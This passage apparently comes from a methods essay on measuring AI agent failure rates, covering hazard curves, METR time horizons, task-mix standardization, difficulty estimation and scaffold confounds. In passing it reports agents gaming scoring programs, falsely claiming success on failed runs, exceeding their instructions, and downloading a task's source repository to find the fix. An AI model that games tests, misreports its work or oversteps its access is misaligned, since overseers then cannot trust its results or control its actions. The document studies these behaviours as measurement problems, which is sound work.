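| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 hours | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

If Hamilton's fits are right, the same agent fails 1.74 times per human hour on six-minute tasks and 0.40 times on four-hour tasks (last column). A laboratory that switched from six-minute to four-hour tasks would therefore see the rate fall by more than three quarters without any change in the agent.

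A worse agent could even appear better. Suppose the laboratory tests an agent with a one-hour horizon on six-minute tasks, and later tests one with a 30-minute horizon on four-hour tasks. With k = 0.6 for both, the second agent's rate is 0.60 failures per human hour, about a third of the first agent's 1.74. If k were above 1, longer tasks would raise the rate instead, and a real improvement could look like a decline.

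The conversion between horizons and failure rates also depends on the shape of the curve. Halving the hazard at every length doubles an agent's horizons only if the hazard is constant, although *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* states that this holds for any curve. For Weibull curves with the same k, doubling the horizon divides the hazard at any given length by 2^k. If k is 0.6, doubling the horizon reduces the hazard by about a third, and halving the hazard makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long.

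So a rate per human hour needs the range of task lengths stated next to it. Reporting H and k together would be better, provided the curve fits over that range.

### One curve from many tasks

The main objection to a falling hazard rate is that no one has observed it directly. The 15-minute and four-hour points on METR's curve come from different tasks, and METR does not follow an agent through an eight-hour task and record when it goes wrong.

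A mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling hazard. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. The agent has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard tasks and four hours on the easy ones.

| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | Failures per human hour (−ln S ÷ t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
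| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 1.27 |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 0.79 |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.35 |

The overall failure rate per hour falls by almost three quarters between 15 minutes and four hours, although each task's hazard is constant. Nearly all the successes on the longest tasks come from the easy half. A Weibull curve through the first and last points has a shape parameter k of 0.53, slightly lower than the figure Ord gives for real agents.

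Ord noted in a footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that averaging over tasks with different hazards would produce a hazard that appears to decline. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that for any logistic curve of METR's type with β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly that curve. Mixtures of tasks with rising hazards can also produce it. The same is true of Weibull curves with k of 1 or less, so Hamilton's estimates cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, however precise they become.

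A logistic curve is in this range, with β at 1 or less, whenever its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. The four- to sixfold gaps between the two horizons that Kwa and colleagues report meet that condition.

Tasks of the same length differ in how often an agent succeeds at them. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on length, an agent's repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The observed figure was 83%. Errors in the human times add to this variation, because some tasks recorded as long are really short. Such errors would also flatten the curve and lower k.

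### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the curve leaves out. If an agent has a constant hazard on a task, its chance of succeeding in both of two independent runs equals its chance of succeeding once on a task of the same kind that is twice as long, because the total exposure is the same. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. In the example above, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on 58% of 15-minute tasks and in a single run on 58% of 30-minute tasks.

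The gap between the single-run and both-runs curves therefore depends on how the hazard changes during a task. In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs equals the chance of succeeding once at a task 2^(1/k) times as long, where k describes the hazard within a task, not the shape of the overall curve. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, about 3.2 if k is 0.6, and less than 2 if the hazard rises.

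Zhao applied this test to METR's two published sets of results. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that implies a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data, the intervals indicated a hazard that rises over at least part of the range. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Under Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a within-task k of 0.6 would make it about ten times shorter.

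The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than the evidence against a clearly falling one. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising hazard in Zhao's main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Runs can also have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault that affects a whole batch, and this would look like a rising hazard. Zhao guards against this by comparing runs from different batches. This was possible for five of the ten models, and three of those five still pointed to a rising hazard.

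Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same as tasks get longer, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. If long tasks require skills that short ones don't, k could exceed 1 because difficulty grows faster than human time, even if the agent doesn't become more error-prone during a run.

For a laboratory comparing two generations of agents, the failure rate per human hour depends on the lengths tested, whether the cause is a falling hazard or a mixture of easier and harder tasks. For someone using an agent, the cause affects whether a retry is likely to work. If failures come mostly from a group of hard tasks, a failed run is a sign that the task is hard, and the same agent will often fail again. If tasks of the same length are equally hard and the agent is most likely to fail early in a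 run, a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Zhao proposes an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations by cutting the same task off at several lengths, running the agent many times at each, and inserting errors to see whether it recovers.

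## Comparing agents on tasks of matched length

The failure rate per human hour changes with the lengths of the tasks in a test, so it is hard to use for comparing two agents tested on different lengths. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing both agents on tasks that take a person the same time, or by testing each agent on tasks at the same multiple of its own 50% time horizon, such as exactly as long as the horizon or half as long. These two methods can give opposite answers about the same pair of agents.

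### Same length or same multiple of the horizon

Comparing agents on tasks of the same length shows whether a newer agent is safer or more reliable at the work the older one used to do. METR's time horizons are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With those horizons, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 gives failure rates of 50% for Sonnet and 21% for Opus on one-hour tasks, and 79% and 50% on 320-minute tasks.

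Matching by horizon shows how agents behave at the edge of their ability, but not whether they fail less often, because an agent's horizon is defined as the task length at which it fails half the time. A laboratory that always tested its newest agent at that agent's horizon would report a failure rate of about 50% every year, however fast its agents improved. If all agents' curves have the same slope, their failure rates also match at every other multiple of the horizon. With a slope of 0.8, every agent fails about 25% of tasks at a quarter of its horizon and 75% at four times its horizon. A shared slope is a reasonable approximation because it predicts held-out results better than separate slopes do, a METR finding that Fithian confirmed on 11 of 12 measures.

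Agents tested at their own 50% horizons have the same failure rate, but they can fail in different ways. Suppose an older and a newer agent each attempt 100 tasks at their own horizons, and each fails 50. The older agent claims success in 10 of its failed runs and the newer agent in 40. In the remaining failed runs, they report that they did not finish. The newer agent therefore gives its users four times as many faulty results labeled as finished. The agents can also differ in what they do during successful runs, for example in how often they exceed their instructions.

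Some failure modes change the measured horizon, depending on how they are scored. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, it counted runs that gamed the scoring program as failures and measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting those runs as successes would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Measuring how often the model games tests at its horizon therefore requires first deciding how to score those runs.

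Matching agents at a multiple of their horizons other than one is also less exact than a shared slope suggests. Fithian argues that because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A task a tenth as long as an agent's horizon is therefore nearly as hard as one at the horizon if that horizon is 30 minutes, but much easier if it is 5 hours. A researcher could instead match on the observed failure rate, by choosing for each agent a length at which it fails, say, one task in five.

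### Doubling per task, falling per hour

Suppose agent A has a horizon of one hour and exceeds its instructions in 3% of one-hour tasks. Agent B, a later model, has a horizon of eight hours and exceeds its instructions in 6% of eight-hour tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | × 8 |
| Tasks at the horizon with the failure mode | 3% | 6% | × 2 |
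| Rate per human hour | 3% | 0.75% | ÷ 4 |

B's rate per task is twice A's, but its rate per human hour is only a quarter of A's. (Simple division is close enough when failures are this rare. The more exact formula, −ln(1 − F) ÷ t, gives 3.05% per hour for A and 0.77% for B.) Someone who supervises a fixed number of assignments, all at the limit of what the agent can do, will therefore see twice as many incidents with B. If the amount of work is fixed instead, B will produce fewer incidents. For example, 800 human hours of work would make 800 tasks with 24 expected incidents for A, but 100 tasks with 6 expected incidents for B.

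Neither rate shows whether B is safer than A on one-hour tasks. That depends on what causes the failure mode:

- If the risk is the same in every human hour, B will exceed its instructions in about 0.8% of one-hour tasks.
- If B exceeds its instructions only in runs that fail, it does so in 12% of them, since it fails half its tasks at the horizon. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 predicts that it fails 16% of one-hour tasks, so the rate would be 1.9%.
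- If B misreads its instructions at the start of a run, length makes no difference and the rate would be 6%.

B's rate on A's tasks could be anywhere from a quarter of A's to twice A's, and the only way to find out is to run B on one-hour tasks.

### Standardizing to one task mix

Most tests contain tasks of many lengths. When two agents have faced different mixes, direct standardization recomputes their failure rates as if both had faced the same one:

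1. Sort the tasks into bins by human time, such as under one hour, one to four hours, and four to sixteen hours.
2. For each agent and each bin j, divide the number of runs with the failure by the number of runs. This gives the rate F_j.
3. Choose a weight w_j for each bin, equal to its share of the common task mix. The weights add up to 1 and are the same for both agents.
4. Multiply each rate by its weight and add up the results.

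The standardized rate is therefore

F = Σ w_j F_j

Here are invented rates for one failure mode, with two possible task mixes:

| Task length | Older agent | Newer agent | Weight, mostly short mix | Weight, mostly long mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1% | 2% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1–4 hours | 4% | 3% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 6% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Standardized rate, mostly short mix | 2.2% | 2.5% | | |
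| Standardized rate, mostly long mix | 6.4% | 4.3% | | |

The newer agent is slightly worse on the mostly short mix and a third better on the mostly long one. The weights can reverse the ranking because the newer agent is worse in one bin and better in the other two. If one agent had the lower rate in every bin, the weights could change the size of the gap but not which agent does better. A standardized rate is therefore much more informative when the rates for each bin appear next to it.

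The right weights depend on the purpose of the comparison. Weighting by the older agent's task mix shows how the newer agent would perform on the older agent's tasks, while the newer agent's mix shows how the older agent would have performed on current tasks. A company choosing between the two should use the mix of tasks it plans to assign.

Evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give to similar tasks. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and Fithian compares three ways to weight the tasks, each of which averages over a different hypothetical population of tasks. Weighting every task equally gives a family of 16 tasks 16 times the influence of a family with one task, while weighting every family equally gives both the same influence. METR's compromise divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, which gives the larger family four times the influence.

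Changing the task population can greatly change a comparison between agents. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 to 59 times GPT-4's. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new task suite and random noise, and thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

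Both agents need runs in every bin with nonzero weight. If the older agent never attempted a task of four hours or more, its failure rate in the last bin is undefined. Dropping that bin for both agents and rescaling the other weights gives a valid comparison, but only for tasks under four hours. Estimating the missing rate from a fitted survival curve makes the result depend on the shape of the curve. For task completion, a researcher can reasonably assume that an agent with a four-minute horizon would fail almost every eight-hour task. A researcher cannot make a similar assumption about a specific failure mode, such as exceeding instructions, because an agent that gives up in the first minute of an eight-hour task may never reach a point where it could exceed them.

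The missing runs may be impossible to add later. METR re-estimated only 14 of its original 33 models on the revised suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the scaffold. Laboratories that expect to compare generations of agents should therefore run their current agent on tasks well beyond its horizon while they still can.

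Bins also need to be narrow, unless both agents run the same tasks. In a bin of one to four hours, the older agent's runs might be mostly on tasks of about an hour and the newer agent's mostly on tasks of nearly four, so their failure rates would still reflect a difference in task length.

### Where the long tasks run out

METR's January 2026 suite has too few long tasks for the newest agents, and Fithian puts the upper end of its range at 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated and said stronger models would need longer tasks.

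To find the limit of the earlier, 170-task version, METR had already calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR suspected were faulty. METR cautions that this method picks the luckiest agent on each task after the fact, and doubts that any combination of the agents could do nearly as well with one attempt per task.

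If GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks, its horizon is probably longer than any task in the January suite and well past the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable. A researcher could still use that suite to compare it with an older model on one-hour or eight-hour tasks, but not to study it on tasks as long as its own horizon.

The horizon is uncertain even within the range of the suite. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. A researcher who gave the model 320-minute tasks to test it at its horizon might be testing it at 0.4 to 1.9 times its horizon. With a slope of 0.8, the model would fail between 34% and 62% of a new set of such tasks.

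Measuring the rate of a rare failure mode takes many more runs than estimating a time horizon. At six runs per task, the 31 tasks of eight hours or more provide 186 runs. If a failure mode appeared in none of them and all the runs were independent, its true rate could still be as high as 1.6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). But repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, and Fithian's model gives less weight to extra runs for that reason. If failure modes repeat as consistently as failures do, six runs of a task may provide little more information than one. With 31 independent observations, the upper limit would be 9%.

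An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between rates of 3% and 6%, as in the example of agents A and B, requires about 750 independent runs of each agent. METR runs a model about 1,000 times in total across tasks of all lengths. Comparing rare failure modes within each length bin would require far more tasks than METR has, or much wider bins.

The longer tasks in the November suite from Kinniment and colleagues partly fill the gap, though most of the human times are estimated. The suite's open-ended tasks allow comparisons without human times, because successive models can attempt the same assignment and human graders can judge the results. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task of designing an AI evaluation, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to provide a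 failure rate yet.

### Errors in the human times

METR's human times are usually based on only about four attempts per task. According to Fithian, METR lacked enough valid attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) calculated how much this uncertainty affects the results. Including it widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

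The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out when we compare agents. If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, the rates per human hour for agents A and B would be 1.3% and 0.33% instead of 3% and 0.75%, and A's rate would still be four times B's. The effect of faulty tasks can cancel out in the same way. When METR left out seven tasks it considered problematic, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage.

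Errors in the recorded human times do not cancel out if they grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times of long tasks would be too short compared with those of short ones. If the people timed on A's one-hour tasks would need 16 hours for B's eight-hour tasks, B's rate per human hour would be an eighth of A's, not a quarter.

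Estimated times could be wrong in the other direction. If the tasks that METR's researchers estimated at eight hours really took two, B's rate would be 3% per human hour, the same as A's, and the improvement would disappear. An error that large is plausible for a single task, but to produce this result, most of the long tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction. Comparing both agents on the same tasks avoids the problem, because a wrong time then puts a task in the wrong bin for both.

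## Separating task difficulty from task length

Tasks matched by length can still differ in difficulty. Moving a large program to a new version of a library may take a programmer a day, but the edits are routine. A bug fix may change only two lines and still be harder, because finding those lines takes a rare insight into how the program works.

### How closely length and difficulty go together

In most task sets, longer tasks are also harder, because they have more places to go wrong and people spend longer on problems they find hard. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 earlier tasks based on which models failed each one. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human completion time. The tasks range from single computer operations to hours of research engineering, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation more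 likely.

On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the corresponding figure was 45%. That comparison included only puzzles that at least one model had solved, because the difficulty of the others can't be reliably estimated from results alone. It therefore left out any short puzzle that no model solved.

The correlation makes it hard to separate the effects of length and difficulty. If the two share 81% of their variation, a regression that uses both to predict how often a failure mode occurs will estimate each effect with 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 5.3 times the variance it would have if they were unrelated. A researcher would need about five times as many tasks to get the same precision. Most of the information for separating the effects comes from long easy tasks and short hard ones.

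### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found some tasks that were short but hard. They analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents, built from 14 models and 8 scaffolds, on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Almost every agent attempted every task. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by no agent, 29 were solved by every agent, and 416 were contested (solved by some agents but not others).

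Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks needed no more than ten changes in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of these tasks would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight less than an hour. The fixes were about the same size as those for 25 simple tasks that every agent solved, averaging 4.8 changes compared with 3.8.

One of the twelve failures involves matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, the library doubles a chart's resolution setting and then saves the doubled value, so the setting doubles again each time someone saves and reopens the chart. A three-line change fixes this by restoring the original value before saving. The best agent worked out that the value was doubling but spent 61 steps trying to stop it by editing four files of display code. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to misjudging where to make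 the change or how broad to make it.

Some of these tasks may be faulty rather than hard. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes that differed in detail from the original fix, and others checked for features missing from the description. The twelve unsolved tasks also had more tests to satisfy than the 25 solved ones (2.4 against 1.2 on average), which could reflect either harder problems or overly broad tests.

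Each agent also had only one run per task, so a task that no agent solved may still be possible. If 19 agents each had an independent 10% chance of solving a task, there would be about a 14% chance that all of them failed. Outcomes do vary between runs. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of agents on scientific software, 28% of model-task pairs produced both a success and a failure within three attempts.

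### Failed runs are longer, until the task is the same

Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the lengths of successful and failed runs, measured in agent steps rather than human time. They made the comparison in two ways and got opposite results.

| | Within each agent | Within each contested task |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Model and scaffold | Task |
| Allowed to vary | Task | Model and scaffold |
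| Result | Failed runs were 14% to 112% longer, for all 19 agents | Successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and failed agents 39.6; successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%) |
| Alternative explanation | Agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take more steps | Stronger agents may take more steps on any task |

Every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. An agent's failed runs could therefore be longer simply because they were mostly on harder tasks. Comparing agents on the same task removes that explanation but introduces differences between agents, such as how much they read before editing and how thoroughly they test their work.

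Both results can occur even if failing has no effect on the length of a run. In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. Each agent takes a fixed number of steps on easy tasks and a fixed number on hard ones, whether it succeeds or fails.

| | Steps, easy task | Easy tasks solved | Steps, hard task | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 40 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
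| Weaker agent | 30 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

For each agent, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones: 57 steps versus 47 for the stronger agent, and 43 versus 33 for the weaker one. But when runs are grouped by task difficulty, the successful ones are longer, averaging 36 steps versus 32 on easy tasks and 58 versus 54 on hard tasks. This is because more of the successful runs come from the stronger agent, which takes more steps.

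Some of the extra steps that Majgaonkar and colleagues found in failed runs therefore probably came from harder tasks. *Agent Meltdowns* gives better evidence that problems during a run make it longer, because it simulated faults while keeping the system and task the same.

Separating the effects of task and agent in ordinary work requires the same agent to attempt the same task several times. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used such data to study programs that try to predict, during a run, whether it will fail. They scored each program by the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

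In their example, one agent solved the first of two tasks in nine runs out of ten and the second in one out of ten. A program that rates every run by its task's failure rate, using nothing from the run itself, scores 0.9 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every run the same rating. On full task sets, this method scored up to 0.945 overall. Real predictors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks early in a run, although they did better later. A feature that seems to predict failing runs may therefore mostly reflect task difficulty.

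### Estimating difficulty from a table of results

Item response theory, the exam statistics behind METR's logistic curve, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. METR bases difficulty on human time, but researchers can also estimate it from agents' results. In the simplest form of the theory, the Rasch model, the probability P that an agent completes a task is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

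An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With an advantage of 1 it succeeds 73% of the time, and with a disadvantage of 1 it succeeds 27% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of success. Researchers can estimate it from a table of results with a row for each agent and a column for each task, by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale by, for example, setting the average ability to zero.

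Suppose an older agent attempts tasks X and Y many times, while a newer agent attempts Y and Z. Each fails 62% of its runs overall.

| Task | Estimated difficulty | Older agent's success | Newer agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.5 | 50% | Not run; predicted 73% |
| Y | 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| Z | 1.5 | Not run; predicted 12% | 27% |

Both agents attempted task Y, where the log-odds of success are −1 for the older agent and 0 for the newer one, so the newer agent's ability is higher by 1. Setting the average ability to zero puts the older agent at −0.5 and the newer one at 0.5. The older agent succeeds half the time on X, so the difficulty of X equals that agent's ability, −0.5. The same method gives the other two difficulties and the predictions for the missing runs. If both agents attempted all three tasks equally often, the model predicts that the older one would fail 70% of its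 runs and the newer one 50%. The raw failure rates were equal only because the newer agent had harder tasks.

The comparison depends on the shared task, Y. Without it, the newer agent's results would be consistent with any ability, because the estimated difficulty of Z could be adjusted to match. When two sets of results have few agents in common, *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) links them by treating an agent's ability as the sum of its model's contribution and its scaffold's. This works because the same model or scaffold often appears in both sets, even when no pairing of the two does.

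A simpler measure of difficulty is the share of agents that fail a task. But Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that this share also depends on how capable the agents are. If only weak agents have attempted a task, its failure rate will be high even if the task is easy. Item response theory corrects for this. However, when every agent attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks agents in the same order as their raw success rates.

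Even then, it places tasks and agents on a common scale. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents attempted each of 250 security tasks four times, and 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability. Researchers can use such estimates to standardize failure rates by difficulty, or by difficulty and length together, with the same weighted average as for length alone.

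### When difficulty contains the failures it should explain

Estimating difficulty from agents' failures is circular, because a task counts as difficult when agents fail it, whatever the reason. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) note in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that a task's fitted difficulty may partly reflect whether the task is possible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar the agents are with it.

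One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires a new option with a specific name that the description doesn't give. Agents succeeded in only 9% of attempts, which placed the task among the hardest tenth of SWE-bench Verified, but it may look hard because its description is incomplete. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved the task and, in its written reasoning, recalled the option from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 could also reproduce the original fix for another Django task from memory. Agents solved that task 72% of the time, which gave it a below-average difficulty, but it may look easy because the answer was in the models' training data.

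An estimate of task difficulty can include the effect of a failure mode in the same way. Suppose two agents have equal ability on many other tasks. On one more task, the older agent succeeds in 80% of runs and the newer agent in 40%. The newer agent would also have succeeded in 80%, but in half of those runs it exceeded its instructions, which the graders counted as failure. If the researcher estimates difficulty from the older agent alone, the expected success rate is 80% for both, and the newer agent falls 40 percentage points short. If the researcher includes both agents, the expected rate is 60% and the shortfall is only 20 points, so half of the failure mode's effect is counted as difficulty. If every agent in the table exceeded its instructions equally often on this task, the researcher would see no shortfall.

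The choice of agents matters even if they share no failure mode. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that testing different agents could change which tasks count as unsolved. Later models may already solve some of the twelve short tasks, either because they are more capable or because they were exposed to the answers.

### Ways around the circularity

The smallest change is to estimate difficulty only from agents outside the comparison. The estimates seem to change fairly little when any one agent is removed. On tests that don't involve agents, Sun and colleagues refitted their estimates leaving out one model at a time and concluded that 12 models were enough. Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of their results at random, and the new difficulties still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But neither check would detect a failure mode shared by the whole group used to estimate difficulty.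 That group should also exclude agents built on the same models as those under comparison, since Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same model tended to fail the same tasks even in different scaffolds.

Researchers can also predict difficulty from a task's description, tests and reference solution, even if no agent has attempted the task. Krsteski and Meyer tried this on 5,230 tasks from 17 test sets. The rank correlation between their predictions and the difficulties fitted from agents' results was 0.40 when they trained the predictor on other tasks from the same sets, and about 0.23 for new sets. Those correlations are too weak for matching individual tasks by difficulty. Prediction also doesn't remove the circularity, because the predictor is trained on difficulties estimated from other agents' failures.

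Human ratings don't depend on agents' results, so an agent's failure mode cannot affect them. However, they measure what people find hard, which may differ from what agents find hard. SWE-bench Verified has only four categories of estimated time, and the twelve unsolved tasks fall into the two shortest. A researcher who used those categories to measure difficulty would expect agents to fail few of these tasks and might wrongly blame a particular failure mode when they failed all of them.

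Running both agents on identical tasks makes an estimate of difficulty unnecessary. Under the Rasch model, consider only the paired runs in which exactly one agent succeeds. The ratio of the newer agent's wins to the older agent's is

P₁(1 − P₂) ÷ (P₂(1 − P₁)) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

where the subscript 1 refers to the newer agent and 2 to the older one. The difficulty b cancels out. On task Y in the example, the newer agent alone succeeds in 37% of pairs and the older agent alone in 13%, a ratio of about 2.7, or e^1. The same ratio would apply to an easier or harder task, though pairs with different outcomes become rare at either extreme. A similar comparison works for a failure mode, by counting the pairs in which only one agent exceeds its instructions.

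Comparing two agents on the same task controls for difficulty only if the task is equally hard for both, which can be untrue when one model has seen the answer. OpenAI reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A newer model may have had more exposure to the answers than an older one. Private tasks written after both models finished training would reduce this problem.

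Finally, researchers can set the difficulty themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents graded versions of scientific problems, such as identifying a few or many interacting ions. The order of difficulty within each problem therefore came from its design, although the broader versions may also take longer. The researchers also estimated the models' knowledge and reasoning abilities from separate questions, not from the agents' runs. An experiment can separate difficulty from length by making a task harder without adding work, or longer without making any part harder. Sinha and colleagues did the latter by having models add up a long list of numbers.

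## Holding the scaffold fixed

Two agents can attempt identical tasks and still differ in scaffold as well as model. Mehtiyev and Assunção collected runs of two Anthropic models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, with the following failure rates:

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 66.4% | 33.4% | 33.0 points |
| OpenHands | 47.0% | 29.6% | 17.4 points |

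Comparing the older model in SWE-agent with the newer one in OpenHands would show a fall of 36.8 percentage points. If the scaffolds were swapped, the fall would be 13.6 points.

### What a scaffold decides

Everything a scaffold controls, from the model's tools to the rule for stopping, can cause a failure or hide one.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and calculation. Thirty-three runs ended because the scaffold had accumulated more text than the model could accept, and 27 of these were by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a single scaffold. In another 314 runs, the evaluation software had removed earlier web addresses to shorten the context, which is the text a model reads before each action. Anthropic's page-fetching tool then rejected those addresses because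 they no longer appeared in the context, and the run ended with an error. A simple count of failed runs would attribute all of these failures to the model.

Tools can cause failures too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a set of software tasks and ran three models on them in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds gave agents a different version of the program Node from the grader's. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with its own version, which crashed the grader, and the run counted as a failure. Tools also determine what an agent can do wrong. When the researchers left network access open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the repository the task came from, where it might find the fix, in 25 of 642 runs. With the network closed, no agent could do this, even if it was inclined to.

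A scaffold that automatically resends failed requests hides errors that the model might have handled badly, and one with a low token budget cuts off runs that would have succeeded. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the model's results were still improving near the limit of 8 million tokens. METR raised the limit to 32 million to check whether it was holding the model back, but the time horizon barely changed.

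The rule for handling runs that reach the time limit can matter more. In tests by Dan and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of 642 runs. The researchers graded whatever the agent had written by then, and 65 of the 78 passed. The model's overall failure rate was 5.1%, but it would have been about 15% if they had counted every run that reached the limit as a failure.

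### Who makes each decision

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, show how a scaffold can do so much of the work that the model hardly matters. In their test, an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. It must fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean set of records. The researchers define three levels according to who makes these decisions:

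| Decision | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch every page | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model |
| Retry or skip after a fault | Scaffold | Model | Model |
| Remove duplicates and summary rows | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model |
| Write the final records | Scaffold | Scaffold | Model |

The original test was at level 0. Claude and Kimi, a model from a different laboratory, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also flawed because it checked the submission's format and the agent's own report but not the records themselves, so a set of invented records scored the same as the correct set.

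Fixing the scoring alone left every model tied, because the scaffold was still doing the models' work for them. Their scores differed clearly only at level 2 with scoring against the true records, where Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1 and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored zero.

Level 2 requires the model to write out the whole cleaned data set, so a weak model can score zero because it copies badly, even if it handles faults well. Level 1 should separate copying from fault handling, but models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so it could not show which models were better at deciding whether to skip.

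Suppose a laboratory tests an older agent at level 0 and a newer one at level 2. The newer agent sometimes gives up after a failed request, but the older one never does because its scaffold always retries. Giving up would seem to be a new failure mode, even though the older model might also have given up if its scaffold had let it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a test supports claims about a model only if the model makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. Otherwise, researchers should let the model make those decisions or attribute the score to the whole system.

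### How much the scaffold changes the failure rate

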